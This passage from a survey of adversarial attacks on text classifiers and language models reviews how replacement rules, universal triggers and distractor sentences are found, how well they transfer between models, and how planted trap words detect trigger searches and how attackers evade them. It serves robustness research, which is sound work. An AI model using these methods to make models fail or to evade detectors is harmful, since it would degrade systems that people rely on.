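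By contrast, extra training hardly helped with misspelled words, even for a version of ESIM that could read individual characters. Adding examples may therefore not fix every kind of failure the rules describe, although this finding comes from only two networks, both older than BERT.

A test of reasoning about numbers produced the third outcome. ESIM regained all its lost accuracy after training on 100 examples, but became worse at ordinary inference. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of the test. For instance, when a hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than", the right label was "neutral" 95% of the time.

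By these criteria, the failures behind the SEARs look like gaps in the data, since most of them disappeared and ordinary accuracy held up. The lack of "which" questions in the visual model's training set is consistent with this. However, Ribeiro and colleagues added rewritten copies from the whole training set, far more examples than Liu and colleagues had in mind. Arockiaraj and colleagues also attribute their classifier's weakness to its data, but the evidence for this is weaker, because triggers still lowered its accuracy by 35 points after 100 rounds of repair.

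A quick recovery can also be misleading. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) trained a BERT model to compare numbers in sentences, such as a marriage that lasted "more than 7 years" and one that lasted "more than 2 years". With 10,000 or more examples covering a wide range of numbers, the model seemed to have learned the task. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, this would point to a gap in the original data. But when the researchers trained the model only on numbers from 30 to 49, its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples, and had apparently stopped rising. They suspect that the model mostly memorised pairs of numbers. If so, the fault was at least partly in the model, and the first test did not reveal it.

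The model did better with a grammatical pattern, in which sentences like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" are equivalent. It could apply what it learned from one verb to other verbs. But training on simple sentences prepared it less well for complex ones, so a developer would need to vary the sentence structure in the training examples more than the vocabulary.

### Tests on rules left out of training

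The obvious way to check a repair made with SEARs is to train on some of the accepted rules and test on the others, but Ribeiro and colleagues do not report such a test. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) has the closest equivalent, which uses the CheckList tests, including the invariance tests.

They trained BERT models on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and CheckList tests. In one version, every kind of test appeared in training, but the final evaluation used new examples. In another, they left one kind of test out of training at a time and then evaluated the model on it. In the hardest of the three versions shown here, they left out a whole class of tests, such as all those involving negation. The scores below are harmonic means of the pass rate on the tests and the accuracy on ordinary data, so a model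 must do well on both to score highly.

| Task | Before training on tests | Kind of test seen in training | Kind of test left out | Whole class left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

Retraining the reading comprehension model produced a gain of 22 points on familiar kinds of edit but only 0.6 points on unfamiliar ones. When a whole class of edits was left out of retraining, the model did worse than before. The sentiment model's gains mostly carried over to unfamiliar edits. Retraining can therefore produce a general improvement, but it may do so on one task and fail on another, and testing only on familiar edits would not reveal the failure.

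Training a model on one rule can teach it to get examples of another rule wrong. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are different questions. A model that has seen only questions of the first type may learn that swapping the names never matters. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) reports similar harm with edits that change the correct label. A model trained on examples with inserted words did much worse on examples with replaced words than a model trained without edited examples.

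Luz de Araujo and Roth also show how a model can pass tests of this kind without getting better. When they trained the reading model on CheckList tests alone in the second stage, its exact-match score on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some of their models learned to return the first word of the passage, or a full stop, whatever the question was. Because a constant answer never flips when the input is edited, a low flip rate after a repair is evidence of improvement only if ordinary accuracy has held up, as it did with the SEARs. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on such tests for now.

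### Catching triggers instead

For triggers, a developer can also leave the weakness in place and try to detect the attack. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) plants extra weaknesses in the model for the attacker to find. To protect the label "positive", for example, the method adds a phrase such as "queen gambit" to negative training reviews and labels the results positive. An attacker's gradient search then tends to find the planted words or similar ones. A second classifier checks the model's last layer for the pattern these words produce.

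In most experiments, the method caught up to 99% of attacks and raised false alarms on less than 2% of normal texts. Attackers can avoid the most obvious traps by skipping the 20 best candidates at each step of their search, but with five planted words per label, the method still caught 85% to 100% of these attacks, depending on the model and dataset. The method was much less effective when attackers had access to the second classifier and could search for triggers it would miss. It also doesn't protect against rules such as color → colour, because people set those off without searching for them.

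## Do rules found on one model recur on others?

To test whether a rule recurs, a researcher has to find it on one model and apply it unchanged to another. Ribeiro and colleagues did not do this for SEARs. They ran a separate search on each of their two question-answering models and noted that the models had similar bugs. Both searches drew their paraphrases from the same translation models, which made some overlap likely. The published lists contain only rules that worked, so a reader can't tell how many of one model's rules would have failed on the other.

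### Replacement rules on six fact-checking systems

In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues tested rules found on one model against others, but on a different task. The systems check short claims against Wikipedia and label each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A correct label of supported or refuted counts only if the system also finds the right evidence. The researchers searched for SEARs on NSMN, the best system in a recent competition, and applied the rules to new claims. They then ran the competition's top four systems and two simpler baselines on the edited claims.

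| System | Score in the competition | Score on claims edited by NSMN's rules |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 64.0% | 47.9% |
| HexaF | 62.3% | 50.2% |
| Enhanced ESIM | 61.3% | 46.8% |
| Transformer | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Baseline with ESIM | 36.9% | 28.1% |
| Baseline with Decomposable Attention | 27.7% | 21.8% |

The competition used different claims, so the differences are approximate. The rules appear to have done nearly as much damage to HexaF and Enhanced ESIM as to NSMN, and none to the Transformer system. Thorne and colleagues also tried the rules that Ribeiro and colleagues had found for their film-review classifier. These had much less effect. The average score of the six systems was 55.2% on unaltered claims, 52.6% with the film-review rules and 42.2% with NSMN's rules.

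However, many of the edited claims were faulty. The researchers checked about 100 claims from each set and found that only 62.5% of those edited by NSMN's rules were grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's guidelines, compared with 97% of unaltered claims. The rules often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted words such as "only", which can change the correct label. Every system that classifies such a claim correctly is then marked wrong, which looks like a weakness the systems share. Faulty claims probably explain only part of the 13-point fall in the average score, because an ungrammatical claim often keeps its label. But they could explain all of it, since the share of faulty claims rose by 34.5 points.

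To adjust for this, Thorne and colleagues multiplied the average error rate by the share of correct claims. For NSMN's rules, this gives 57.8% × 0.625, or about 36%, which is lower than the 43% for unaltered claims. The adjustment is rough because it assumes that systems make errors equally often on correct and incorrect claims.

*AtomEval* (2026), a later study of the same task, shows that faulty edits can account for almost all of an apparent recurrence across models. When the language model Mistral-7B rewrote claims by leaving out facts, the rewrites changed the verdict of one fact-checking model in 78.4% of cases and of another, based on BERT, in 49.9%. When the rewritten claims also had to pass an automatic validity check, the rates fell to 0.27% and zero.

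The time needed for the search also limits such tests. Finding rules with all 9,999 development claims took Thorne and colleagues more than two months. A search with 1,000 claims took about a day, but the rules it found were less damaging and only 55% of the edited claims were correct.

### Triggers on models that the search had not used

Universal triggers are easier to test for transfer because the same words go in front of every input. Wallace and colleagues searched for SNLI triggers on two models and tested them on a third. The trigger "nobody" lowered the third model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%. The five best entailment triggers lowered it by an average of 90 percentage points, slightly more than on the two models used in the search.

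However, the held-out model closely resembled the other two. All three were trained on SNLI, and the held-out model was a version of one of the others, Decomposable Attention, that used ELMo embeddings. Almost any added word can also lower accuracy on entailment pairs, and adding "nobody" may change their right answer. The result for neutral pairs is more informative because their right answer should stay the same. On those pairs, "nobody" lowered the held-out model's accuracy from 83.0% to 13.6%.

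On SQuAD, triggers transferred unevenly. The researchers found triggers on BiDAF and tested them on three other models: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that reads characters. The table shows how often each model returned the planted answer. The figures in brackets are for the planted answer without the surrounding trigger words.

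| Question type | BiDAF (attacked) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% (0.6%) | 14.2% (3.2%) | 49.7% (12.9%) | 20.6% (0.0%) |
| Who | 48.3% (13.8%) | 21.9% (14.5%) | 4.2% (1.0%) | 15.4% (10.4%) |
| When | 44.0% (28.6%) | 20.8% (19.2%) | 31.4% (26.5%) | 18.0% (7.7%) |
| Where | 46.7% (16.9%) | 9.4% (5.4%) | 5.9% (0.6%) | 9.4% (0.2%) |

Some of this apparent transfer comes from the planted answer. QANet returned the planted date for 20.8% of "when" questions, but the trigger words added only 1.6 points to what the date achieved alone. The "why" trigger is the clearest case of real transfer. It helped on every model and worked better on the ELMo version than on the model it came from. The ELMo version was also the most accurate of the four on ordinary questions, so its higher accuracy did not protect it.

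Wallace and colleagues then searched for triggers using two copies of BiDAF that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point for training. The new "who", "when" and "where" triggers did worse than the earlier ones on the original BiDAF but better in seven of nine tests on the other models. On the ELMo version, for example, the success rate on "where" questions rose from 5.9% to 30.7%. So a trigger found on one copy of a model depends partly on chance features of that copy's training.

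The best-known figure from this work, given in the paper's summary, is that a trigger made 72% of "why" questions return the planted answer, which is higher than any figure in the table. The researchers removed tokens from the "why" trigger while querying the ELMo model and kept the version that worked best. Dropping "known" and some punctuation raised success on that model from 49.7% to 72.9%. The test was black-box because it used only the model's answers, but the researchers reported the result on the same model they had used to choose the shorter trigger. The full trigger succeeded only 31.6% of the time on BiDAF, whose gradients they had used to find it. The 72% is a fair estimate of what an attacker with access to the ELMo model's answers could achieve, but not of how well an unchanged trigger transfers.

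### Transfer between 63 classifiers

A comparison of three or four models can't show which similarities make failures recur. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63. Sixty were combinations of a few design choices:

- **Architecture.** An LSTM reads a text in order, a BiLSTM reads it in both directions, and a CNN looks for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words.
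- **Tokenisation.** The input was words, characters or both.
- **Embeddings.** Word embeddings started out random or came from one of three ready-made sets, GloVe, word2vec and fastText. Models that read both words and characters used ELMo.
- **Capacity.** The networks had between one and six layers.

The other three were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a family of larger models pretrained on a large amount of general text. The researchers trained every model on two tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and sorting articles from the AG News collection by topic.

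The researchers attacked each model with two programs that replace words with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. PWWS replaces the most promising words one after another, while GA keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best. The researchers then drew 500 altered texts from the successful attacks on each model and counted how many also fooled each of the other models.

Raw transfer rates can mislead because some models are easier to fool than others. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained each model twice with different random seeds, attacked one copy and tested the altered texts on the other. This gives a base rate, which is the transfer rate between two models with the same design and data. In their hypothetical example, model A has a base rate of 90% and model B has a base rate of 60%. Altered texts from a third model fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time.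 Relative to the base rates, the third model's failures transfer better to B, whose rate is 10 points below its base, than to A, whose rate is 20 points below, even though A has the higher raw rate.

The researchers then changed one design choice at a time. The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate fell below the base rate.

| What differed | News, PWWS | News, GA | Reviews, PWWS | Reviews, GA |
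|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The factors rank in the same order in every column, but the sizes of their effects differ. With PWWS, a different tokenisation led to a drop of almost 29 points. With GA, the drop was no more than 5, so how much model design matters depends heavily on the search method. The factors also partly overlap. Only the models with ELMo read both words and characters, so part of the effect of tokenisation may come from ELMo's pretraining.

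### Why transfer is not symmetric

Failures may carry over from one type of model to another but not in the other direction. The next table gives transfer rates for news articles with PWWS, without subtracting the base rates. Each row is the type of model attacked, and each column is the type tested.

| Attacked | LSTM | BiLSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
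| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Altered texts that fooled an LSTM fooled models in the BERT family only 19.0% of the time, but those that fooled the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. A developer who tests a rule on an old, simple model and then switches to a stronger one may therefore find that most of the failures disappear. Someone who finds a failure on the stronger model has more reason to expect it on other models.

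Yuan and colleagues suggest that models in the BERT family rely on more of the words in a text than other models do. When they hid each word in turn in a news item that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update", most models depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP". Replacing "Storage" with "depot" sharply lowered the score of the correct topic in several word-based models but hardly lowered it in BERT. This is only one example, but the explanation fits the asymmetry. An attack on a model that relies on many words has to disturb more of them, so it is likely to disturb the few that a simpler model relies on.

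### Mining rules from a group of models

So far these failures are single altered texts. To turn them into rules that apply to many models, Yuan and colleagues searched on a small group of models at once. They began by choosing the group, which machine-learning researchers call an ensemble. Let r(s, t, a) be the share of altered texts made by attacking model s with program a that also fool model t. The quality of a group S is

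f(S) = (1/|T|) Σ_{t∈T} max_{s∈S, s≠t} min_{a∈A} r(s, t, a)

T is the whole collection of models and A is the set of attack programs. For each target t, the formula takes each group member's lowest transfer rate across the attacks, then keeps the highest of these rates. Suppose one member transfers to a target at 40% with one attack and 30% with the other, and a second member at 35% and 33%. Their lowest rates are 30% and 33%, so the target contributes 33%. Averaging over all targets favours groups whose members cover different kinds of model, much as the SEAR objective favours rules that break different inputs.

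A genetic algorithm searched for a good group of models. It started with random groups, merged pairs of good ones, drew new groups from the merged sets, and occasionally swapped in another model. The groups it found usually transferred better than those a senior researcher picked by hand, especially when the groups were small. Groups larger than six brought little further benefit, so the researchers used six models.

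They then mined the rules in four steps:

1. Average the six models' logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives to each label before converting them into probabilities.
2. Go through the training texts and replace one word at a time with each of its allowed synonyms.
3. For each replacement, add the fall in the correct label's score to the rise in the scores of the other labels.
4. Average this sum over all the texts with the same correct label in which the same replacement is possible. The result is the rule's salience.

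In symbols, with g(x; z) for the averaged score of label z on text x, and x̂ for the text after replacing w with ŵ, the salience is

h(z, w → ŵ) = average of { g(x; z) − g(x̂; z) + Σ_{z′≠z} [g(x̂; z′) − g(x; z′)] }

Suppose the group scores a favourable review at 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative", and a replacement changes these to 2 and 1.5. The salience for that review is the fall of 1 plus the rise of 0.5, which is 1.5. The prediction is still positive, so a search for SEARs would discard the replacement. This method keeps it, because several such changes together may alter the prediction.

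To attack a new text, the program looks up its correct label and makes the replacement with the highest salience for that label. It repeats this with the remaining words until it reaches the researchers' limit of 30% of the words. The program never queries the model under attack.

### How well the mined rules worked

The table gives the share of texts on which each attack succeeded. PWWS and GA ran a new search on each model. PWWS used an average of 176 queries per news article and 98 per film review, and GA used 381 and 131.

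| Texts and models | Mined rules | Rules from PMI alone | PWWS | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| News, LSTM | 75.9% | 45.1% | 64.1% | 80.7% |
| News, CNN | 75.1% | 39.7% | 76.1% | 88.7% |
| News, BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| Reviews, all 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| Reviews, LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| Reviews, CNN | 89.1% | 84.3% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
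| Reviews, BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On news articles, the rules did as well as PWWS but used no queries. The 63 models include the six from which the rules came, but this makes little difference to the averages. Even if the rules had succeeded every time on those six, their average success rate on the other 57 would still be about 66% for news and 86% for reviews.

BERT was much harder to fool, as it was in the tests of single altered texts. GA still fooled it on 65.5% of the news articles, about twice as many as the rules did, so BERT had many failures that the rules missed.

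These percentages can reflect several rules applied to the same text. In a 20-word review, the program could replace six words, each under a different rule. The 87.7% success rate therefore can't be compared with the 2.2% flip rate of color → colour, which changes one word in the few questions that contain it. Yuan and colleagues do not report how much each rule contributed. They also do not compare their rules with randomly chosen synonyms, so it is unclear how much of the damage would come from replacing almost a third of a text's words with less common ones.

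Three altered news articles fooled all 63 models. In one, "contract" replaced "cut" in a reference to NASA's budget, and in another "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush". These synonyms have the wrong sense, but the topic of each article is still clear, so the models' errors are probably real.

The researchers repeated the whole process on SNLI and tested the rules on three models not used in the search. The rules succeeded on 72.4% of the examples for ESIM, 73.8% for Decomposable Attention and 68.4% for XLNet, a large pretrained model like BERT. TextFooler, which queried each model about 24 times per example, did about as well, with 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7%. This experiment gives stronger evidence than the earlier one that the rules extend to unfamiliar models, although all three were trained on SNLI. However, a loose synonym can easily change the correct label in this task, so the results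 are weaker evidence of real errors.

### Rules made by counting words

The rules from PMI, which measures how strongly a word and a label are linked, test how far the training data alone can predict these failures. Yuan and colleagues gave each replacement a salience of

[PMI(w, z) − PMI(ŵ, z)] + Σ_{z′≠z} [PMI(ŵ, z′) − PMI(w, z′)]

This has the same form as before, but uses word counts instead of the models' scores. It favours replacing a word typical of the correct label with one typical of another. The resulting rules succeeded on 79.0% of film reviews, not far below the 87.7% for the mined rules, but on only 39.6% of news articles, compared with 69.0%. The researchers attribute the gap to the models' scores, which also reflect each word's context and how the networks process it.

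Their published examples for film reviews include these:

| Correct label | Replacement | PMI with "positive" | PMI with "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | web → network | 6.478 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 6.478 |
| Positive | brilliant → brainy | 6.168 → 0.000 | 4.109 → 6.478 |
| Negative | toilet → bathroom | 0.000 → 6.478 | 6.478 → 0.000 |
| Negative | routine → everyday | 2.230 → 6.478 | 6.400 → 0.000 |

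Oddly, these very different words have exactly the same values, most likely because 6.478 is the maximum, reached by any word that occurs with only one label, and 0.000 means the word never occurs with that label. A word that appears in one favourable review would then get the same value as a word that appears in fifty, all favourable. A reversal from 6.478 to 0.000 may therefore reflect a few reviews instead of a strong bias in the data. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem on SNLI by adding 100 to every count. The scale is also unusual, because ordinary PMI with two equally common labels cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

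### Two other kinds of rule

Some work on "universal" rules doesn't test them on a second model. Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*, looked for rules that misspell words. Each rule is a sequence of small procedures that each swap two given letters ("rock" → "rcok"), delete a letter or insert one ("film" → "filam"). The program goes through the sequence, makes each edit for which it finds matching letters, and stops after five edits to a text.

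A single type of procedure fooled a film-review classifier at most 3% of the time, mainly because it rarely found matching letters, so the researchers evolved combinations. In each generation, the program assembled procedures into random rules. For each procedure, it measured how often the rules containing it changed the classifier's verdict and how often the procedure found something to edit. It then replaced the worst fifth on each measure with new random procedures. After 100 generations, the best rule changed 38.67% of the verdicts, compared with 9.29% for a random search.

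Li and colleagues call these rules independent of the model and report a rate of just over 20% on a second classifier. But they evolved new rules for that classifier instead of applying the old ones, so the result shows that the search works on both networks but doesn't show that any single rule works on both. Both networks take whole words as input, so a misspelling probably turns a familiar word into an unknown one. If so, the rules might well transfer to other word-based models, but would be less likely to affect one that takes characters as input.

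Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tested transfer directly in *Model Robustness with Text Classification*. They used a gradient search on a CNN that classified Amazon reviews of electronics, and collected replacements that changed its classification. The resulting rules each replace an adjective before a noun, for example good → fantastic, nice → good or small → tiny. They then applied the rules to two other models, an LSTM and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), and varied the number of words they changed. The table shows each model's accuracy, with the CNN's figures from the white-box attack on that model included for comparison.

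| Words changed | CNN | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.9% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 88.4% |

A single change lowered the LSTM's accuracy by about as much as the CNN's, but DistilBERT's by only one point. After three changes, all three models had lost between 4 and 5 points. Singh and colleagues think one replaced word matters less to DistilBERT because the model represents each word partly through the words around it. Yuan and colleagues suggest something similar about BERT.

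These losses are far smaller than those from the mined rules, partly because the program changed at most three words in a review of up to 256. The fall in accuracy also probably understates the number of correct answers lost, because it subtracts the errors that a rule corrects, and replacing "good" with "fantastic" should make a favourable review easier to classify. On unfavourable reviews, the replacement plausibly causes real errors. One review complained that a station "with good reception" was difficult to find, and replacing "good" with "fantastic" changed the model's classification from unfavourable to favourable.

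### Shared data or shared design?

Models could fail under the same rule because they were trained on the same data or because they process text in the same way. Most of the experiments cannot separate these causes, because every model in them was trained on the same dataset. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for triggers that also work on apparently unrelated models.

The argument for shared data as the cause is that the failures can be predicted from the data. Word counts in SNLI indicate which words will push models towards "contradiction", and PMI rules, which were made without using any model, fool most of the film-review classifiers. Both results would be unlikely if the failures came only from the design of the networks.

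But training models on the same data does not ensure that they share failures. Yuan and colleagues trained word-based and character-based models on the same news articles. Altered texts that fooled word-based models with random starting embeddings fooled other models of that kind 45.7% of the time, but character-based models only 21.4%. A word-based model stores "storage" and "store" as separate entries in a table, while a character-based model receives the letters themselves, most of which the two words share. The training data may link a word to a label, but tokenisation affects whether the model can still detect that word after it is replaced.

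Pretraining makes it harder to separate the effects of shared design and shared data, because models that start from the same pretrained network share its design and what it learned from its data. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats a common pretrained network as a separate source of shared errors. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison of inputs, the transfer rate was highest between models with ELMo embeddings, at 67.9%, although these models differed in architecture and depth.

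Further training can weaken such inherited faults. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) describes triggers found on the pretrained model RoBERTa-large without using any particular task. The triggers also worked on classifiers built from BERT-large that classify a text by filling in a blank, a method that keeps them close to the pretrained model. On classifiers that had gone through ordinary training for a task, triggers from a similar search did only slightly better than random ones. This training had changed the models' internal representation of a text much more than the triggers did.

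Song and colleagues found fluent triggers on an LSTM trained on SST and tested them on two other models. The triggers lowered accuracy by 14% to 51% on BERT trained on the same reviews, and by 18% to 34% on an LSTM of the same architecture trained on the longer reviews of IMDB. A trigger can therefore still work when either the architecture or the training data changes. The ranges overlap, so they do not show which change matters more. Both datasets also consist of film reviews, which probably contain many of the same links between words and sentiment.

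*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) describes a program trained to undo attacks on a BERT sentiment classifier by rewording the altered text. Without further training, the program raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT under TextFooler attacks by an average of 16.6%, and it helped RoBERTa more than BERT. The researchers suggest that attacks on the same dataset tend to make similar changes. This evidence is indirect because it comes from a defence, and the four classifiers are closely related. A program that only replaces odd words with common ones might also help any of them.

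The features models learn may predict their shared errors better than either their data or their architecture. In experiments on image classifiers, *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that models with many learned features in common made many of the same errors, even when their architectures differed. Models with few features in common did not always make different errors. None of the studies of text rules measured features in this way.

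The same difficulty arises in studies of ordinary errors in large language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, were similar in size, or were more accurate. But models from one developer probably share training data as well as design, so either could explain the pattern.

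*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It lists overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. Part of the correlation would arise without these causes, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

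A rule such as color → colour would more cleanly separate the effects of training data and model design. Researchers could train each of several designs twice, once on questions with American spelling and once on questions with both spellings, and then apply the rule to all the models. If the rule no longer flipped predictions in any design trained on both spellings, the data would be the main cause. If it still flipped them in word-based models but not in character-based ones, the design would matter too.

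## Do later and larger language models fail under similar rules?

Most of the models in the earlier experiments date from before 2021. Whether current models fail in similar ways depends on three questions: do old rules still work on newer models, does a new search on a newer model find the same kind of rule, and does a rule found on one current model work on another? The answers can differ. For example, a newer model could ignore "nobody" but fail when someone adds a different stray word.

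GPT-2 (2019) provides a small test of whether a rule still works on a larger model. Wallace and colleagues found a trigger for racist text using the smallest version, which has 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The trigger produced explicit racism 63% of the time on that version and 58% of the time on the version with 345 million. With samples of 100 texts, chance alone could produce that gap. But OpenAI trained both versions on the same web pages, so the result is weak evidence about models with different training. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 open models.

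Few studies have retested the old replacement rules, such as color → colour, on current models. Recent researchers have mostly run new searches or applied new edits, so there is much more evidence on the other two questions.

### A search for irrelevant sentences

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would cause errors when added to any mathematics problem. Their targets were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The sentences are universal triggers, but readable ones, because a language model proposes them and the search needs no gradients:

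1. GPT-4o (2024) adds words before or after a problem without changing the problem itself. It then criticises its own edit and revises it.
2. DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) answers the edited problem, and another model compares the answer with the correct one.
3. If the answer is correct, GPT-4o receives the failed attempt and tries again, up to 20 times.

The intended target was DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), but its long reasoning made it too slow and expensive to attack directly, so the search used V3 instead. V3 correctly answered 1,618 of 2,000 problems, and the search found edits that made it fail on 574 of these (35%). R1 gave wrong answers to 114 of the 574 edited problems (20%). When the researchers checked these by hand, only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 genuine failures, or roughly a tenth of the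 edits that had worked on V3.

Most of these edits suited only one problem. The researchers picked out three sentences that could follow any problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

GPT-4o's instructions had also suggested extra punctuation, including a second question mark, which made BiDAF answer incorrectly in 2018, but none of the three final triggers used it.

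Rajeev and colleagues added the sentences to 225 problems and compared the error rates with those on the unedited problems. They tested R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025), a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. In the table, 2.0 means twice the error rate on the unedited problems.

| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | Suggested answer | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
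| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

According to the paper's summary, the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in these results it had no effect on R1 and a small effect on the other model.

The last column may also overstate the effect of the three sentences. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the second figure counts a problem as failed if R1 made an error with any of the three. If R1 made independent errors 1.5% of the time, three attempts at the unedited problem would produce at least one error in 4.4% of cases. The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model, whose reported rate was 8.0%. It is unclear whether the baseline allowed for three attempts. If it did not, chance could explain nearly all of R1's threefold increase.

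The results for single sentences avoid this problem. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, but only from about three errors to about seven on 225 problems. In one example, R1 correctly found that the side of a triangle was 61. With the suggestion added, its working ran into contradictions and it answered 175. A student might also take such a question as a hint, so this trigger is less irrelevant than the cat fact.

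The evidence of transfer comes from two closely related models, V3 and R1, which DeepSeek developed from the same base model. For OpenAI's o1 (2024) and o3-mini (January 2025), the researchers measured only the length of responses. With a trigger, 26.4% of o1's responses were more than one and a half times as long as without one, which does not show that any of them were wrong.

### Irrelevant text on a wider range of models

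*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested the same kind of edit in a larger experiment on 38 models available in mid-2026, including Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and Qwen3.7 Max (2026). Akimitsu wrote two versions of each of 60 graduate-level economics problems. One version contained an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but was not needed for the solution. Each model answered every version five times.

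The extra passage lowered average accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7%. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The models with no reasoning mode also became slightly more consistent from one run to the next while their accuracy fell, so many of their extra errors must have been repeated across runs.

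These losses are much larger than those from the cat fact, probably because Akimitsu's passages look as if they belong to the problem. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), six models became less accurate as mathematics problems contained more irrelevant text. For Grok-3-Beta (2025), the accuracy of individual steps fell from 43% with one irrelevant item to 19% with fifteen.

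Jia and Liang's added sentences lowered the scores of all sixteen reading models they tested in 2017, so this kind of failure has lasted for almost a decade. But Akimitsu's passages, like Jia and Liang's sentences, differ from problem to problem. Akimitsu's experiment therefore shows that nearly all the models share a weakness, but not that any single passage would mislead them on every problem.

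### The same rewrites on several models

A stricter comparison applies the same mechanical edits to every model. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, did this with six sets of multiple-choice questions and four types of edit:

- **Word-level edits** include typos, extra spaces and words that have been split or merged.
- **Padding** adds characters such as quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
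- **Added context** includes emotional phrases and instructions to adopt a persona.
- **Paraphrases** are rewordings by GPT-4o.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over the six sets.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
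| GPT-5 (2025) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B (2025) | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B (2025) | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score by a similar amount. In the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 families, the largest model lost only about two points less than the smallest. Padding's effect varied much more, from a loss of less than one point for GPT-5 to more than 21 for Llama 3.1 8B. A padding rule found on the Llama model might therefore have little effect on GPT-5.

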